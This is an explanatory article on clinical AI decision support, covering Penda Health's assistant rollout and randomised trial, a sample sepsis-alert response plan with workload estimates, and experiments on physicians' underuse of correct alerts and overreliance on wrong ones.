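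Use of the assistant rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Staff said they had been sceptical at first, and some feared it would replace them, but training and support from colleagues had helped. They preferred short answers, choosing the one-paragraph summary about four times as often as the full consultation.

#### Automatic warnings

Penda redesigned the assistant in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The software now checks the notes whenever the clinician moves out of an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then keep the plan unchanged.

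Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much the timing of alerts mattered. Penda first checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard.

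At 15 clinics, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians got the new version of the software. For the rest, the software recorded its warnings without showing them. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the warnings had made almost no difference.

Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a champion to coach colleagues and explain the assistant's strengths and limits. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning. Each clinician also learned their own rate of unresolved warnings and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. Over the following weeks, the rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

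The champions and feedback probably helped, but they can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Penda had also repaired the software. Under heavy use it had become so slow that warnings arrived late, and red warnings hadn't always been visible. No group got the repairs without the coaching. The clinicians with the most unresolved warnings got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest in the tool.

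A resolved warning doesn't necessarily mean better care, since a clinician can sometimes clear one by writing fuller notes. However, independent physicians found that clinicians with the assistant made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it once the coaching had begun, compared with 4% fewer in the first month, although the confidence intervals overlap. Visits with the assistant were also longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

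#### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a smaller benefit.

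A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, so a hospital that counted only ignored warnings would have missed most of the unjustified responses.

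The trial added no incentives to use the assistant. It might have shown a larger benefit with the coaching and feedback used in the rollout, but some of its clinicians had presumably just been through that rollout. The trial also could show little about rare emergencies. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the assistant had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A few such cases could matter a great deal to the patients but hardly change an overall failure rate of 2%.

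#### What carries over to emergencies

The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, so it provides no direct evidence on emergencies. Penda's warnings would also often fail in an emergency because they depend on clinicians typing as they go. Some clinicians at Penda wrote their notes so late that the patient already had the medicine, and staff in a resuscitation room usually have even less time to type. A pop-up that blocks the record could also delay the order the patient needs.

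The feedback should carry over better to emergency care, because a hospital can show doctors how many correct alerts they left unresolved, and it doesn't have to change the alerts to do so. Removing advice that local staff can't follow should also carry over better. Making sure warnings reach someone is even more important in an emergency. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

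### Naming the treatment in the alert

Clinicians may also fail to act on an alert because they have to work out what to do. In the 2020 trial, anaesthetists left about half of the low-blood-pressure alerts untreated, and one suggested reason was that the treatment instructions were complicated. The manufacturer's newer alerts show the most likely cause of the coming fall in blood pressure, such as too little fluid or a weak heartbeat, which narrows the choice of treatment.

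*Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance* (Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of these alerts with 122 surgical patients at several centres. Anaesthetists gave timely treatment that matched the protocol after 77.1% of alerts (95% confidence interval 74.5% to 79.6%). Patients had low blood pressure for a median of only 2.9 minutes.

This is better than half, but every patient in the study had the new alerts, so the study doesn't show that simpler instructions made the difference. The anaesthetists knew the researchers were studying compliance, and may have been keener to comply than those in the earlier trial. The Athens anaesthetists, whose protocol required immediate action, treated 91% of alerts, but their patients also had more high blood pressure. A simpler protocol should therefore still let anaesthetists wait when they have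 a reason to, such as a brief drop in blood pressure that the surgeon is causing.

The first steps in treating sepsis require relatively few decisions, so a hospital can have orders for blood cultures, a lactate test and a suitable first antibiotic ready for the doctor to approve, with any patient allergies shown beside the drug.

### A response plan for one sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital has 420 ward patients and gets one alert a day for every 35 of them, the same rate as Kaiser. That is 12 alerts a day. One in five alerts is correct, so on average 2.4 of the 12 patients have sepsis. A response nurse is on duty at all times.

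The software withholds the alert if the patient is already on antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Otherwise it calls the response nurse's phone and shows the ward nurse a silent flag. The limits below allow for the guideline that patients with probable sepsis should ideally get antibiotics within an hour.

| Minutes after the alert | What should have happened | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The response nurse has accepted the alert | The ward's charge nurse gets the call |
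| 15 | The nurse has read the record, obtained new vital signs, and either closed the alert or called a doctor | The software calls the doctor |
| 35 | The doctor has examined the patient and confirmed, dismissed or postponed the alert | The senior doctor on call takes over |
| 60 | A patient with probable sepsis has received antibiotics | The response nurse goes to find out what is holding them up |

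If the first doctor doesn't come, the senior doctor has ten minutes to decide, which leaves 15 minutes to give the drug. The last check confirms that the patient has received the dose, because an order can be delayed in the pharmacy. If the patient has low blood pressure, the software alerts the nurse and the doctor at the same time from the start.

When two alerts arrive at once, the nurse should see patients with low blood pressure first, then untreated patients in order of risk. The higher score alone shouldn't decide who is seen first, because a patient with a 60% risk whose doctor is already at the bedside gains little from a visit, while one with a 25% risk and no tests ordered may gain a lot.

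#### Recording a dismissal

The doctor can dismiss the alert with one tap on a reason, and each reason leads to a different next step.

| Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Already on treatment | No repeat alerts, and the hospital counts this one as too late |
| Another cause explains the signs | A nurse repeats the vital signs in two hours |
| Wrong measurement | Staff correct the record and the software recalculates the score |
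| Not sure yet | The alert returns in an hour |
| Comfort care only | No more sepsis alerts |

Recorded reasons can reveal problems that a response rate does not show. In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, a study of wearable sensors without AI, staff were counted as having acted on 58 of 78 alerts. The recorded action was "no action taken" for 13 of those 58 and reattaching the electrodes for another eight. Better electrodes could prevent some of those eight alerts, but the 13 "no action taken" entries give no reason that the hospital could address.

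Busy doctors may tap whichever reason for dismissing an alert is listed first. A reviewer should compare a sample of dismissals with the patients' records each month. The hospital shouldn't use the reasons to discipline anyone, or doctors will choose the one that looks safest.

#### The workload

The times and numbers below are guesses for a hospital to replace with its own.

| Task | Times a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
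|---|---|---|---|
| Response nurse screens an alert | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Charge nurse covers an unanswered alert | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ward nurse repeats vital signs | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Doctor examines a patient | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Ward nurse rechecks a patient after a dismissal | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The total is 250 minutes a day, or about 104 minutes for each patient with sepsis. If only 8% of alerts were right, the same work, more than four hours a day, would find about one such patient.

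Screening can also cause underuse. If nurses wrongly close one correct alert in ten, the hospital will miss a patient this way about every four days. The software should therefore reopen a closed alert if the patient's blood pressure drops or the risk rises sharply.

At 12 alerts a day, screening takes about 8% of the response nurse's time, so a new alert will rarely arrive while the nurse is still screening another. At 60 alerts a day, screening would take 42%, and many alerts would go to the charge nurse, who has other work. The hospital would then need a higher alert threshold or a second response nurse.

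Two hours of screening a day can't justify 4.2 full-time posts by itself. The plan is affordable if the nurse also answers other emergency calls and visits high-risk patients, as Kaiser's nurses do, or if several hospitals share a remote screener. A small hospital could give the job to a named nurse on each shift and assign that nurse fewer patients. With a full patient load, the nurse would have to fit screening around patient care, and alerts would be most likely to go unanswered on the busiest shifts.

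## Testing a remedy without causing blind acceptance

Redesigning an alert, coaching staff or setting response deadlines will probably lead clinicians to accept more alerts, including some that are wrong. If wrong alerts are common or unnecessary treatment is dangerous, the remedy can do more harm than the underuse it reduces. That risk depends on how readily clinicians accept wrong advice, which differed greatly between two recent experiments.

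### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both halves. The physicians saw whether each patient recovered before moving on to the next, so they had enough information to discover the error.

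| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
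| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, the labels led physicians to withhold a drug that worked. If they had treated the "less sensitive" patients as often as the others, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered. In Experiment 2, the drug did nothing. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see that these 19 recovered as often as treated patients, but still rated the drug as moderately effective for the "less sensitive" group.

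After seeing all 60 patients, the physicians in Experiment 1 gave the AI an average reliability score of 3.65 out of 5. Those who gave it higher scores didn't follow its labels noticeably more often. Vinas and colleagues didn't ask for this rating in Experiment 2.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found much more resistance. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. The AI recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor that were safe for four of the patients and far too high or too low for the other two.

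The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. If a real system gave unsafe advice one time in 20 and physicians responded in the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Not all of the 276 would be underuse, since more than one dose can be reasonable and the physician's own may be just as good.

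### Why the results differ

The intensivists could judge each recommendation against the patient in front of them, and the errors were easy to recognise. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had no medical history to consult. They could not tell from any single patient that a label was wrong, so they had to track recovery rates in four groups.

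Another difference is that the intensivists chose their own doses before they saw the AI's, whereas the other physicians saw the label first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

Festor and colleagues had also told the intensivists that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Vinas and colleagues told their physicians nothing about validation, and acknowledge that the physicians may have assumed the AI had been validated. Deferring to it was reasonable at first because the disease was unfamiliar, but less so after 60 patients.

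Clinicians can accept a wrong suggestion even when they know the disease and have the evidence in view. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

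A doctor at the bedside can catch a sepsis system's false alarm if a mistyped breathing rate caused it, but can't tell from any single patient that the system overestimates risk in women. A hospital that tests a new display in simulation should therefore include plausible errors as well as absurd ones, and keep them fairly rare. A third of the advice in the intensive care simulation was unsafe, and people who see that many errors may be more alert than staff who see one a month.

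### Pressure to comply

A clinician can recognise bad advice and still come under pressure to follow it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

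This is one nurse's account. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case, but said that AI supports rather than replaces its staff's judgement. The article doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct, but the fluids could still have harmed her. In that case, if Hart had obeyed, an alert log would have recorded a prompt response to a correct alert, so a test must also measure harm from the treatment.

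Pressure had little effect in the intensive care simulation. The "nurse" made three scripted attempts to persuade each physician to accept an unsafe recommendation, and succeeded with only two of the 38, both junior. But a physician can overrule a bedside nurse more easily than a nurse can overrule a charge nurse backed by a protocol.

A hospital can reduce the pressure to accept AI recommendations by requiring staff to assess the patient after each alert but leaving treatment decisions to whoever does the examination. However, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from the central monitoring team were false, and that having to evaluate every one took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk.

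### When a remedy does more harm than good

TREWS users confirmed 54% of correct alerts and 18% of wrong ones within three hours. If a new display raised those figures to 74% and 28%, it would reduce underuse by 20 percentage points and increase overreliance by 10.

If p is the share of alerts that are right, and B and H are the benefit and harm of treatment as before, the average effect of the display per alert is

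0.20 × pB − 0.10 × (1 − p)H

This is zero when

p = 0.10H / (0.20B + 0.10H)

If B is nine times H, the display does net harm when fewer than about 5% of alerts are right. If B is only three times H, perhaps because doctors would have started treatment soon anyway, the threshold is about 14%. If B and H are equal, it is a third.

| Alerts that are right | Extra correct alerts accepted per 1,000 alerts | Extra wrong alerts accepted per 1,000 alerts | Net effect if B = 9H | Net effect if B = 3H |
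|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 95 | −5H | −65H |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | +90H | −30H |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | +280H | +40H |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | +660H | +180H |

Clinicians accept more alerts in every row, including those where the display does net harm. At the Texas emergency departments, where 7.6% of alerts were correct, the display would do net good if B were nine times H, but net harm if B were only three times H.

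A display that raises acceptance of right and wrong alerts by the same amount breaks even only at the ordinary treatment threshold. When B is nine times H, that threshold is 10% instead of 5%.

The same calculation applies to remedies that make clinicians more cautious. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six written cases. Those who got advice with deliberate errors scored lower than those who got error-free advice, although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised test of a possible remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating, derived from three other language models, for each of its answers. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence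 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial reports one overall score for diagnostic reasoning, so it can't show whether the traffic light helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept correct advice or both. Half the cases contained errors, which favours any remedy that increases caution. Suppose a warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of correct advice by 10, and each extra rejection prevents one mistake if the advice was wrong or causes one if it was correct. If half the advice is wrong, the warning prevents ten mistakes per 100 cases and causes five. If only 5% is wrong, it prevents one and causes nine or ten.

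### Why comparing heeded and unheeded alerts can't settle the matter

Comparing the outcomes of patients whose alerts clinicians heeded with those of other patients is a weak test of a remedy, because clinicians choose which alerts to heed, as they chose which to confirm in the TREWS comparison. If the remedy is a new display, it also changes which patients are in each group.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with correct alerts. Clinicians heed the alerts for 500, of whom 50 die, and ignore them for the other 500, of whom 100 die. The new display then persuades clinicians to heed the alerts for 200 of the patients whose alerts they had ignored, and these 200 are less ill than most. Ten of them would have died without the display, and ten still die with it, because responding earlier makes no difference to their survival.

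| | Death rate, alert heeded | Death rate, alert not heeded | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 10.0% (50 of 500) | 20.0% (100 of 500) | 150 |
| New display | 8.6% (60 of 700) | 30.0% (90 of 300) | 150 |

The death rate among patients whose clinicians heeded the alert has fallen, and the gap between the groups has doubled. The hospital could easily conclude that the display saves lives, although as many patients died as before.

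The researchers should compare all flagged patients randomly assigned to the new display with all those assigned to the old one, whether or not anyone responded to the flag. They should also compare deaths among all admitted patients, not only those with recorded sepsis. If the new display leads doctors to order more cultures, the records will contain more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases can fall even if no patient benefits.

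### Randomising by ward or over time

Research on alerts for acute kidney injury, which apply a simple rule to blood test results, illustrates why randomisation matters. Seven of ten non-randomised studies found that patients did better with the alerts, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. Three randomised trials had less favourable results. One of them, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with alerts and 20.9% without, according to an NHS summary.

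Randomising individual patients is difficult when the remedy changes staff behaviour, because a nurse who has learned from the new display will use that knowledge with patients assigned to the old one. Randomising wards reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since patients and staff move between wards. According to Critical Care Reviews, nurses in SCREEN, the large Saudi trial, acknowledged alerts for 12% of flagged patients in the group whose alerts were supposed to be hidden.

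A hospital can also randomise over time. It could switch a display on and off in alternate weeks, but that doesn't work for coaching, which staff can't unlearn. If the hospital intends to give every ward the remedy, it can stagger the rollout across wards in a random order. The analysis then has to allow for other changes during the rollout, such as the pandemic in SCREEN.

A before-and-after comparison is less reliable without a control group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths appeared to fall after a hospital introduced an AI system. When the researchers compared the change with that in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

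#### How many wards

Suppose each ward gets one alert a day and a fifth of alerts are right, as in the response plan for the 420-patient hospital. In a year, a ward gets 73 correct alerts and 292 wrong ones. The same staff answer most of a ward's alerts, so those responses tend to be alike, and each one adds less information than an independent response would. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of alerts they need by

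1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of alerts per ward and r is the correlation between responses on the same ward.

If r is 0.05, a one-year trial needs about six wards per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted correct alerts from 54% to 74%. It needs about 15 wards per group for the same chance of detecting a rise in accepted wrong alerts from 18% to 28%. A hospital with 12 wards could therefore show that its new display reduces underuse but miss an increase in overreliance. It would do better to run the trial with two or three other hospitals.

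#### What to record

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted in time | Underuse |
| Wrong alerts accepted | Overreliance |
| Time from arrival to treatment, including the longest waits | Whether responses speed up care |
| Deaths, intensive care transfers and organ failure | Whether patients benefit |
| Antibiotics and fluids given to patients without sepsis, and resulting complications | Unnecessary treatment |
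| Staff time per alert | Care taken away from other patients |

Reviewers who don't know which display the clinician saw should decide which alerts were right. Researchers should also report results by clinicians' level of experience. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior readers gained most from correct AI advice in one study and were most easily misled by wrong advice in another, so an average across all clinicians could hide harm to patients of junior ones.

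Outcomes are hard to interpret when a study doesn't record how staff responded to the alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes the staggered introduction of an AI at Korean hospitals. Patients with sepsis received stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't measured whether staff acknowledged or acted on the alerts, so they couldn't tell whether the alerts were responsible.

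### Stopping rules

Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide which results would end it and give an independent committee the authority to end it. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a new display may find reasons to continue. SCREEN had no planned interim analysis, but a trial that might increase overreliance needs one.

The committee could use the net-effect calculation to decide whether to pause the trial. If 20% of alerts are right and the benefit of accepting a correct alert (B) is three times the harm of accepting a wrong one (H), the display does net harm when the acceptance rate for wrong alerts rises by more than three-quarters as much as the rate for correct ones. The committee could pause the trial if the data showed this convincingly. It should also review every death or serious complication that might have resulted from unnecessary treatment, without waiting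 for a statistical difference.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks five times and stops whenever the P value is below 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a remedy that makes no difference. The committee can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks, and it can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success.

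The committee should also look at each hospital separately. At the two non-teaching hospitals in Wilson and colleagues' trial, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without, Physician's Weekly reports. Chance may have contributed to the difference, and the alerts changed care so little that they seem unlikely to have caused so many deaths. But the overall result showed no sign of a problem, and a committee that saw such a gap halfway through would have good reason to pause the alerts at those two hospitals while it reviewed the deaths.
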